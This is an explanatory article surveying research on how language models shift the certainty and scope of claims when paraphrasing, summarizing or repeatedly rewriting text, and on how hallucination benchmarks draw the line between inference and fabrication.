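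In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to make scientific findings sound more certain while changing as little as possible. The median edit was two words, and the models often added an adverb such as "clearly". The original and edited versions had almost identical embeddings, so a similarity check would have passed most of the edits.

### How often models change the certainty of a claim

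Belem and colleagues wanted to know how often models make such changes when nobody asks for them. They write *c*(*x*) for the certainty that a text *x* expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source and its rewrite, the difference is:

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Like faithfulness in general, it does not depend on whether the claim is true.

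Nobody can observe *c* directly. Earlier classifiers scored each text separately and gave nearly full marks to any fairly confident sentence. One scored a finding at 0.997 when it "suggested" a conclusion and at 0.999 when it "strongly" supported one. Belem and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.4-mini as a judge to compare the two texts. The judge receives them labelled A and B, with no indication of which is the original, and chooses one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If both answers favour the same text but with different strength, the weaker answer counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

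Belem and colleagues checked the judge by having 129 people compare the certainty of text pairs from a set of 240. Agreement among these people was low, at about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so no single person's answers would make a good standard. The study instead compared each person, and the judge, with the average of the other people's answers. The judge's rank correlation with this consensus was 0.47, and the average person's was 0.34. The judge is thus a rough guide to how readers in general will take a sentence, but a better one than a single reader picked at random.

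The judge may also find differences that aren't there. When an earlier version compared 100 pairs written to be equally certain, it reported a consistent difference in 13. Some of those differences may have been real, since three of the researchers also disagreed about many such pairs. Still, a distortion rate of about 15% is close to that 13% and should not cause much alarm.

The main experiment used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports, half of which the researchers had selected for their uncertainty. Five models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as if for *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites with a change in certainty.

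| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Every model did worst at news rewriting. One paper said its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate, and Claude Haiku changed this to "Scientists have discovered" that they can.

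Most of the changes behind the 75% figure were slight. If only the "clearly" answers count, the rates for news rewriting fall to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The same judge found a change, slight or clear, in 23.9% of news texts that people had written about the same findings, well below the corresponding rate for any of the models. But those writers may have had information beyond the one sentence, so the comparison is rough.

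Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and Llama. On science, both raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On radiology, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it, while GPT-5.4-nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it.

Heavily hedged sentences have more room to become certain, which could by itself make increases in certainty more common than decreases. To check for this, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the scientific sentences with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but models lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

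Shortening partly explains the increase in certainty, since a model that trims a sentence may drop its hedges. But even when news rewrites were within one word of the original length, several models made about half of them more certain than the original.

Larger models still had the problem. In news rewriting, the rate was 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 46.1% for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all three.

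The reason models do this is unclear. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they already agree with, and found no meaningful correlation. Models may instead have learned the confident style of science journalism, or training on human ratings may have rewarded them for sounding decisive, but the study does not test either explanation.

### Settings, instructions and checks

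A model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, but with greedy decoding it always picks the most probable one. In the scientific tasks, greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by raising certainty. The most probable wording is therefore often more assertive than the source, and chance in word choice does not fully explain the distortion.

Instructions help somewhat. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, avoid hallucinating, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. In the scientific paraphrases, the share with raised certainty fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, and the share with lowered certainty fell from about 24% to 21%. Increases and decreases were then about equally common, which helps someone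 who averages over thousands of rewrites, but a reader of a single paraphrase still has about a 40% chance of getting the wrong degree of certainty.

Another option is to have a second model check each rewrite, but rewording the rest of a passage makes a changed qualifier harder to catch. Kaliutau took 80 passages and changed one qualifier in each, such as "often" to "always" or "may" to "will". Four judges compared each edited passage with the original and decided whether the meaning was the same. They did the same for a version in which Gemma 4 31B, one of the four judges, had reworded everything except the edited sentence. Finally, they judged the reworded version again with a checklist covering negation, frequency, scope, certainty and causal claims. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the change.

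| Judge | Edit alone | Edit in a reworded passage | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The edited sentence was identical in all three conditions. Most judges caught the edit when it was the only difference, but they approved the passage far more often when every other sentence had changed too. Approval did not always mean that a judge had missed the edit. DeepSeek approved one reworded passage while noting a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", then rejected the same passage when it had the checklist.

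In a sample of 24 reworded passages, 20 had other possible changes of meaning. Those should have given the judges more reasons to reject the passages, so they are unlikely to explain the extra approvals. The checklist results are less certain because the only acceptable rewrites in the test were copies of the original with a heading added, so nobody knows how many good paraphrases the checklist would make a judge reject.

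### Findings that become too general

A summary can keep every "may" and still claim too much, if it applies a result to more people or circumstances than the source did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two researchers marked a conclusion as generalized if it did any of the following:

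- It described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such a sentence a generic.
- It stated the result in the present tense, where the past tense would limit it to the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

A summary overgeneralized if it contained a generalized conclusion and the original did not. The table gives the percentage of texts with such a conclusion, for the 100 medical abstracts and for the summaries by some of the models.

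| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The paper's main finding is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. This range is in addition to the 20% of abstracts that already had generalized conclusions.

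Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant tends to make them think of one. It seems safer to name what the model should preserve, as Belem and colleagues' last instruction and Kaliutau's checklist do.

The two studies also had different results on randomness. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7, so they recommend low temperatures. In the other study, greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature 0, made certainty distortion worse. Both results may be right, because the studies used different models and one measured scope while the other measured certainty. A low temperature therefore can't be relied on to reduce every kind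 of distortion.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for doctors. The human summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. If 30% of the human summaries had a generalized conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would, which is a little over twice the share.

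These rates combine serious errors with very minor ones. One abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated", which counted as an overgeneralization, though few readers would be misled by it. A summary by Llama is much more worrying. The original said that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

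Peters and Chin-Yee tested models that are now old, and did not assess whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions. *Generics in science communication* (2026) points to a possible cause in newer models. It found that language models rated generic scientific claims higher than either laypeople or scientists did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science while people clearly did not.

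*Journal Watch* also sets a high standard. University press offices do much worse, according to *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), which compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described. It graded causal claims on a scale from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", through "might increase" and "can increase", to "increases". It also checked for advice to readers and for claims about humans based on research in animals or cells.

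| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice than the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim than the paper | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| More inference to humans than the paper | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the models' rates, because the studies counted different things. But they show that people inflate findings too, and that models trained on press releases and news have plenty of examples to learn from. They also suggest that much of the exaggeration in the news starts in the press release, so a journalist who reports the release accurately can still misreport the paper.

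### Drift over repeated rewriting

AI systems can create longer chains of this sort, for example when one model summarizes a report, another rewrites the summary as an email and a third translates the email. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times.

One news story began with a lorry driver who had been fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The chain went through Thai:

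- After 2 rounds, one slab had damaged a car worth "up to" £50,000.
- After 10, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because a large rock came off it.
- After 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it.
- After 100, a small car had received the compensation, and there had been an explosion.

The second version would pass as a slightly careless paraphrase, although it no longer describes the car as a write-off. By the tenth version, the sum is in a different currency and is described as the fine.

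Translating through languages similar to English did much less damage. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost facts more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. When two models took turns and each round passed through four languages, only about 5% of the facts in the text still matched the original after ten rounds. Rephrasing within English also lost facts steadily, even though the prompt asked the models to preserve the full meaning. These models were small and are now old, and hardly anyone translates a text 100 times, so the accumulation of errors matters more than its speed.

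Lower temperatures slowed the drift. At a temperature close to zero, translations through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilized. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. When a model always picks the most probable token, the same input gives the same output, so once a sentence recurs, the chain repeats itself. One model kept changing "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and back. With another, the sentence ended up alternating between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue", so "We" was permanently lost. A low temperature can therefore stop further drift but preserve an error from the first step.

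Belem and colleagues ran shorter chains, in which each model paraphrased its own output up to five times, and compared every version with the original. For scientific sentences, most of the change in certainty came in the first paraphrase, but for radiology sentences certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty barely changed.

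The radiology sentences may have drifted for longer because they had more hedges to lose, 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Sentences that had become more certain rarely changed back, which makes sense because the next paraphrase has nothing to restore a lost hedge from.

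The same thing could happen to the trial plan:

1. The trial may be extended to 14 March if fewer than 200 patients enrol.
2. The trial may well be extended to 14 March if enrolment is low.
3. With low enrolment, the trial will probably be extended to 14 March.
4. Because of low enrolment, the trial will be extended to 14 March.

An editor who compared each sentence only with the one before might accept all of them. "May well" is close to "may", and "will probably" is close to "may well". "With low enrolment", in the third sentence, can mean either "if enrolment is low" or "since enrolment is low", so the third sentence is an acceptable paraphrase of the second, and the fourth is an acceptable paraphrase of the third. But the fourth sentence reports low enrolment and a definite extension, neither of which is in the first.

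The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a checker accepts any rewrite whose certainty is within *t* of the previous version. After *n* rewrites, all it can guarantee is:

|*c*ₙ − *c*₀| ≤ *nt*

If each paraphrase can acceptably shift a claim's certainty by up to 0.1, five paraphrases can move it from 0.4 to 0.9. If increases and decreases are equally likely, they partly cancel out, and the typical total shift grows only with the square root of the number of paraphrases. If most shifts go the same way, the total grows roughly in proportion to that number. A small bias towards certainty therefore matters much more in a chain than in a single paraphrase.

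Other kinds of change may share a direction too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared people's revisions of their essays with GPT-5-mini's. The model's revisions moved further from the originals than people's did, and mostly in the same direction, even when it was told to make minimal edits. The study measured this with embeddings, which reflect wording as well as meaning, so it does not show how much of the meaning changed.

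Checking each rewrite against the original avoids the problem, because the permitted difference stays at *t* however many rewrites there have been. The original must be passed along with the text, because someone who receives only the fourth sentence about the trial cannot tell that the extension was ever in doubt.

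## Summaries: where annotators put the line between inference and hallucination

A summary doesn't have to keep its source's wording, and a good one often states something the source only implies. Someone summarizing the trial plan could fairly report that the trial is due to end before 14 March, since otherwise nobody could extend it to that date. If they added that 14 March is Albert Einstein's birthday, that would also be true, but it would come from the summarizer and not from the plan.

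Annotators, who label AI outputs so that researchers can count hallucinations, have to decide how much inference to allow in a summary. They have set different limits, and a model's hallucination rate can depend heavily on which limit they use.

### From "benign" hallucinations to formal classes

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) classified names and other entities that a summary could not have taken from its source as factual or non-factual hallucinations. FaithBench, a 2024 benchmark, applied a similar idea to any stretch of text in a summary. Its annotators could label a hallucination "unwanted", or "benign" if common sense, logic or world knowledge supported it and a reader would find it acceptable or even welcome. They could also label text "questionable" if people would disagree about whether it was a hallucination.

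The last two labels depend on the annotator's taste, and annotators can apply them to plain mistakes. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article about a day of golf with five holes-in-one, which equalled a record. Camilo Villegas hit two of the five. A summary wrongly said that he tied the record with his two, but one of FaithBench's four annotators called the sentence benign and two called it questionable.

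Ding and colleagues built a benchmark, VeriGray, with stricter definitions. Let *D* be the source document, *s* a sentence in the summary, and *E* world knowledge from outside the document. *E* excludes knowledge of the language, which annotators may always use. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", and ¬*s* is the negation of *s*.

| Class | Condition | Example for the trial plan |
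|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in *s* | If enrolment stays below 200, the trial could be extended to 14 March. |
| Implicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but *s* is not explicitly supported | The trial is due to end before 14 March. |
| Out-dependent | *D* ⊭ *s*, but (*E* ∪ *D*) ⊨ *s* | With fewer than 200 patients, the trial may be extended to Einstein's birthday. |
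| Fabricated | *D* ⊭ *s*, *D* ⊭ ¬*s* and (*E* ∪ *D*) ⊭ *s* | With fewer than 200 patients, the trial will be extended to 14 March. |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ ¬*s* | The trial cannot be extended. |
| Ambiguous | *s* or *D* has several readings, which belong to different classes | The trial may be extended to 14 March. |

A seventh class covers sentences with no factual content, such as "Would you like to learn more?"

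The label "ambiguous" suits the excerpt in the last row, because whether the plan supports it depends on the sense of "may". However, "fabricated" is a harsh label for changing "may" to "will", because that class also includes inventions with no basis in the source.

The definitions work only if *D* and *E* do not contradict each other, which Ding and colleagues assume. A single factual mistake in the source would create a contradiction between them. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so no sentence could then count as fabricated.

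### The green jacket

Another summary sentence for the same golf article shows what the out-dependent class is for. According to the article, Jack Nicklaus became the youngest wearer of "a green jacket" in 1963 and received his sixth in 1986. The summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times.

1. The article establishes that Nicklaus has six green jackets. It doesn't say what a green jacket is for, so *D* ⊭ *s*.
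2. Nothing in the article rules out six Masters wins, so *D* ⊭ ¬*s*.
3. The winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. This fact belongs to *E*, and the annotators cited Wikipedia for it.
4. With that fact added, six jackets mean six wins, so (*E* ∪ *D*) ⊨ *s*.

The sentence is therefore out-dependent. If annotators had to choose between "faithful" and "unfaithful", a golf fan would probably choose "faithful" and someone who had never watched golf might choose "unfaithful", even though both had read the article correctly.

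The new class doesn't settle every such dispute. To a golf fan, "wearing the green jacket" is practically an idiom for winning the Masters. If it is an idiom, readers need only know the language to understand it, so the sentence is implicitly supported. In practice, *E* is narrower than the definition suggests, because annotators had to find evidence through Bing and cite a web page. If they couldn't find a page confirming a true addition, they would have had to label it fabricated.

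### How much text falls in the middle

VeriGray has 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Ding and colleagues took the articles and some older summaries from FaithBench and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students labelled the sentences and reviewed each other's work. They judged 61% of the sentences explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported, 9% out-dependent, 12% fabricated, about 3% contradicting and fewer than 1% ambiguous.

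About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were fabricated or contradicted the source, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B (all three models are now old). Another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous, so its hallucination rate rises from 6% to 22% if annotators count those sentences as hallucinations.

The difference is even larger when a benchmark counts unfaithful summaries rather than unfaithful sentences, as many do. VeriGray's summaries average about five sentences. If each sentence independently has a 6% chance of being unfaithful, then 1 − 0.94⁵, or 27%, of five-sentence summaries have at least one unfaithful sentence. If the chance is 22%, then 71% do. Independence is only an approximation, but Ding and colleagues found that a sentence was hardly more likely to be unfaithful when the one before it was.

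Automatic detectors handled the clear cases fairly well. Ding and colleagues first left out the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences and asked each detector to separate faithful from unfaithful ones. GPT-5, with access to relevant web pages, did best and caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences. Of the sentences it flagged, 75% were unfaithful. DeepSeek-V3 caught only 21%, though 90% of its flags were correct.

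Every language model that Ding and colleagues tested had low recall on the middle classes, missing many of the sentences that belonged there. The models mostly labelled out-dependent sentences as supported. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models used their own knowledge without detecting that they had done so. For example, a model whose training data links the green jacket to the Masters may treat the article as though it mentioned the Masters.

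Giving GPT-5 web pages made its out-dependent labels correct more often but did not help it find more of these sentences. The annotators had saved those pages while labelling, so a detector searching the open web would have a harder task. GPT-5 may have had another advantage because it was one of five models that Ding and colleagues used to look for mistakes in the annotators' labels.

The distinction between explicit and implicit support is also useful for deciding which sentences to check. GPT-5 with web pages labeled more than 60% of the sentences explicitly supported, and less than 4% of those labels were wrong, so an editor with limited time could concentrate on the rest.

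### When true additions count as errors

Many tests of hallucination use a short reference answer in place of a source document. Almost anything a model adds to such an answer goes beyond the reference. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied what this does to the labels. For an answer *a* and a reference *R*, they distinguish two criteria:

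- Under reference faithfulness, *a* is a hallucination if it has any claim *c* for which *R* ⊭ *c*.
- Under factual correctness, *a* is a hallucination if it has any claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or which is specific and false.

Suppose the question is "What is J. D. Salinger's most famous novel?" and the reference is "The Catcher in the Rye". An answer that names the book and adds that it came out in 1951 is a hallucination under the first criterion but not the second.

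Valjakka and colleagues had three small models answer 300 questions each. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second labelled 300 of them, with strong agreement (a kappa of 0.81). Seven LLM judges then labelled the answers with a prompt for each criterion. The table shows the share of Mistral-7B's answers that three of the judges labelled as hallucinated. These shares are calculated from the published differences between the judges and the human annotator, who labelled 51% as hallucinated.

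| Judge | Prompt for reference faithfulness | Prompt for factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 59% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 52% |

Mistral's hallucination rate on the same answers could therefore be 52% or 99%, depending on the judge. Under the first prompt, a hallucination is any claim that the reference does not support, and the judge must not use outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 seems to have applied this literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have accepted many true claims that the reference did not support. Claude's labels are closer to the human ones, but a researcher who wanted the strict criterion might prefer GPT-5.4.

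To test whether the additions were responsible, Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. Another model shortened each answer to its core only by deleting words. People checked the results and rejected two, which left 138 pairs. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. With the strict prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of the original answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to accepted, and four went the other way.

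Additions caused more than half of these false alarms, and something else caused the remaining 23.2%. They count as false alarms only if the goal is factual correctness, and Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness to the source may be the right goal for summaries.

Their result still matters for summaries because it shows that two judges can apply the same written rule very differently. But the effect on a published rate should usually be smaller for summaries. A news article supports far more claims than a three-word reference does, so fewer true statements fall outside it. VeriGray's 9% is a better guide to how many summary sentences are open to this dispute.

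### When one bad sentence gets through

Other labels are too lenient. Most benchmarks treat a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, but many of them have just one human label for the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether annotators really apply that rule. If *y*ᵢ is 1 when sentence *i* is faithful and 0 when it isn't, the rule gives a summary of *n* sentences the score

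min(*y*₁, ..., *y*ₙ)

An annotator who goes by overall impression may behave more as if the score were

(*y*₁ + ... + *y*ₙ) / *n*

A three-sentence summary with one error scores 0 by the first formula and 0.67 by the second.

Zhang and colleagues had five open-weight models judge every sentence in four benchmarks, and compared both scores with the existing labels. The average matched the labels better for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

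Judges' own mistakes could also explain this result, because the minimum is very sensitive to them. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of good sentences, it will flag at least one sentence in 57% of perfect eight-sentence summaries. Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for the comparison to be valid. All five judges appeared accurate enough, but the check covered only 25 summaries per benchmark.

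HaluEval, one of the two benchmarks with consistent results, is weak evidence of how people judge summaries. Zhang and colleagues treat its labels as human, but Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator, and researchers produced its hallucinations by telling a model to hallucinate. In the other benchmark, AggreFact-Other, the average had a correlation 0.03 to 0.11 higher, but neither score matched the labels closely.

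The manual review is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that had been accepted as faithful although all five judges flagged at least one sentence. They then checked a sample of the sentences that all five had flagged:

| Benchmark | Accepted summaries with a sentence flagged by all five | Flagged sentences that were really unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
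| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

If the sample is typical, roughly 30% of the summaries that annotators accepted in AggreFact-Other have a real error, compared with 1% or 2% in AggreFact-CNN. A hallucination rate based on whole-summary labels is therefore probably too low, by an amount that varies widely between benchmarks. A detector can also score well on such labels by accepting the same errors that annotators accepted.

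### Labels reconsidered after seeing a model's reasons

If people overlook errors, a model could point them out and let people decide. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* with two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each checked every summary, explained their verdicts, and quoted the first hallucinated words they found. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. They saw the original label and both models' reasons, and used their own understanding of "hallucination".

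When both models' labels differed from the original, the reviewers chose the models' label in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. The share of summaries labelled as hallucinated rose from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval. The SummEval increase seems to include only the 100 disputed cases that the reviewers examined. If the other 142 followed the same pattern, the share would be about 23.5%.

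Atasoy and colleagues conclude that models can catch subtle errors that expert annotators miss. That is plausible, but the models' reasons may also have swayed the reviewers. When both models reported a hallucination in a summary originally labeled consistent, the reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. When both models found a summary consistent that was originally labeled inconsistent, the reviewers agreed with them in only 27 of 40. A quoted phrase with a reason for rejecting it is persuasive, and a reader who focuses on that phrase can nearly always find some way it goes beyond the source. A second group of reviewers who saw the same summaries without the reasons would have shown how much the reasons mattered.

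The reviewers also had to call every case either hallucinated or consistent. In a similar exercise, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, allowed a third answer, "ambiguous". They collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used language models to find 344 in which a model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that three other judges accepted. The researchers reviewed these and classed 159 as ambiguous, 117 as wrong labels and 68 as errors by the model. In one ambiguous case, the article called a football club "United" and the statement to be checked called it the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United.

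Overall, at least 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label. The true shares could be higher, because nobody reviewed examples in which the models agreed with a bad label. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck, a small specialized detector, from second place to fifth out of nine.

The corrections mostly went in the opposite direction from those of Atasoy and colleagues. The number of supported examples rose slightly even though the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones, so most of the wrong labels must have marked supported statements as unsupported. Old benchmarks therefore don't always undercount hallucinations.

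### A strict source-only rule or common knowledge?

Written rules about inference vary as much as the labels do. *AgenticSum* (2026), a paper on summaries of clinical records, accepts a statement only if the record makes it explicitly and unambiguously. Anything that requires inference or medical knowledge counts as unsupported. A judge prompt in *FaithLens* (2025) is looser and accepts whatever the document "strongly implied".

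*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule between these for answers based on retrieved documents. Annotators could reason from the article and look up general terms, but they could not look up particular events, dates or people. In one example, an article about *Toy Story 5* quotes Pete Docter without giving his job. An answer that calls him Pixar's chief creative officer counts as unsupported, even though it is true.

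The table applies the rules to that answer, the sentence about Nicklaus and one of VeriGray's implicitly supported sentences. In the VeriGray example, the article says that two athletics championships were awarded without bidding, and the summary says that the later one was "not the first".

| Rule | "Not the first" | Six Masters wins | Docter's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgenticSum* | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
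| Chen and colleagues | supported | probably supported, if "green jacket" is a general term | unsupported |
| Ding and colleagues | implicitly supported | out-dependent | out-dependent |
| *FaithLens* | supported | depends on what the judge knows | depends on what the judge knows |

The best argument for a strict rule is that it lets anyone check a summary using only its source. This matters most when a wrong guess could hurt someone. If a record says that a patient takes metformin, a summarizer might infer type 2 diabetes. But doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, and the next doctor to read the summary would have no reason to suspect that the diagnosis was a guess. Maynez and colleagues also found that over 90% of earlier models' additions were wrong.

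However, nobody can follow a ban on inference literally. Vectara's leaderboard uses the instruction "Do not infer" and limits summaries to 20% of the original length. A model can hardly shorten a text that much without sometimes replacing "apples, pears and plums" with "fruit", which is a trivial inference. A workable strict rule has to allow whatever follows from the source and the meanings of its words, as VeriGray's two supported classes do. *AgenticSum*'s rule, as written, does not allow this.

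Despite the errors they found, Maynez and colleagues argued for accepting additions that improve a summary and agree with both the document and background knowledge. People who write summaries naturally draw on what they know. For example, most readers would learn more from "six Masters wins" than from "six green jackets."

The argument is stronger for conversations, where people leave out what they both know. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) calls the summarizer's attempt to supply this missing information "circumstantial inference". If Priya messages a colleague, "Stuck outside Reading again, start without me", a summary that says her train is late is helpful and probably right, but she might be in a car.

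Allowing common knowledge is a problem because people don't all know the same things. Even with a written rule and examples, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.46), although the researchers had deliberately selected difficult answers. A true addition can also misrepresent the source. If a lawyer asks what a witness statement says about a company's director, and the summary adds the director's name from a news report, the lawyer may wrongly believe the witness named him.

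That example suggests the choice should depend on the summary's claimed fidelity. A summary presented as a report of what a document says should include only what the document entails, because readers will attribute everything in it to the document. A summary meant to explain a subject to newcomers can add well-known facts, provided they are true and, ideally, marked as background. The user's instructions can also determine what is allowed. If the user told the model not to use its own knowledge, explaining the green jacket violates that instruction, even if the explanation is helpful.

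A published hallucination rate needs a separate figure for the middle classes. On Vectara's leaderboard, GPT-5 and several other reasoning models had rates above 10%, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. Stronger models may invent more when they summarize, or they may explain and connect more, which would fit the large share of GPT-5's sentences that VeriGray's annotators put in the middle classes. A single rate can't distinguish between these two explanations.

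## Scoring wording errors and meaning errors separately

A single hallucination rate also doesn't show whether a model got the wording or the meaning wrong. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers, many of them about Islamic law and scripture. In one of its two datasets, an answer counts as hallucinated even if its main conclusion is right and only a quotation, date or citation is wrong. A correct ruling that misquotes a verse therefore gets the same label as an invented ruling.

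The annotators of that dataset gave yes-or-no labels, marked the wrong words, explained what was wrong with them and sorted the errors into types. They agreed almost as well on the broad type of error (a kappa of 0.86) as on the yes-or-no label (0.92), but the competition used only the yes-or-no label.

Some research on what models memorize already separates wording from meaning. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes between reproducing a training text word for word, learning its facts well enough to answer questions about them, and imitating its style while changing its content.

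### A procedure in six steps

An evaluator who has both an output and its source could proceed as follows:

1. Identify the claimed fidelity of each span of text. Quotation marks, a label such as "verbatim" or a request for a transcript all indicate exact words. Published tests mostly avoid this step by fixing the format. Kartáč and colleagues, for example, told models to put their excerpts in a set place, so a program could find them. Doing it for ordinary answers is a proposal.
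2. Check the wording with a string match wherever the output claims exact words or the user asked for them. This is already common.
3. Check the meaning of everything, including exact quotations. Many evaluations check whether a source supports each claim, but few check whether a quotation leaves out a condition.
4. Record whether the output misstates its own fidelity, for example by putting a paraphrase in quotation marks. A separate score for this is a proposal. The competition's other dataset has something similar for certainty, because its annotators don't count a wrong answer as a hallucination if it admits to being unsure.
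5. Weight the errors by the harm they could do. Kartáč and colleagues do this for unsupported claims, but extending it to misquotations is a proposal.
6. Report the results separately. Several evaluations publish more than one score, but a standard set like this one is also a proposal.

The table applies steps 1 to 4 to four statements that an assistant might make about the trial plan.

| Statement | Claims exact words? | Wording | Meaning | Misstates its fidelity? |
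|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan says, "If enrolment stays below 200, the study could run until 14 March." | yes | wrong | right | yes |
| The study could run until 14 March if enrolment stays below 200. | no | not scored | right | no |
| The trial will be extended to 14 March if fewer than 200 patients enrol. | no | not scored | wrong | no |
| The plan says, "The trial may be extended to 14 March." | yes | right | wrong, because the condition is missing | arguably, because the full stop suggests a whole sentence |

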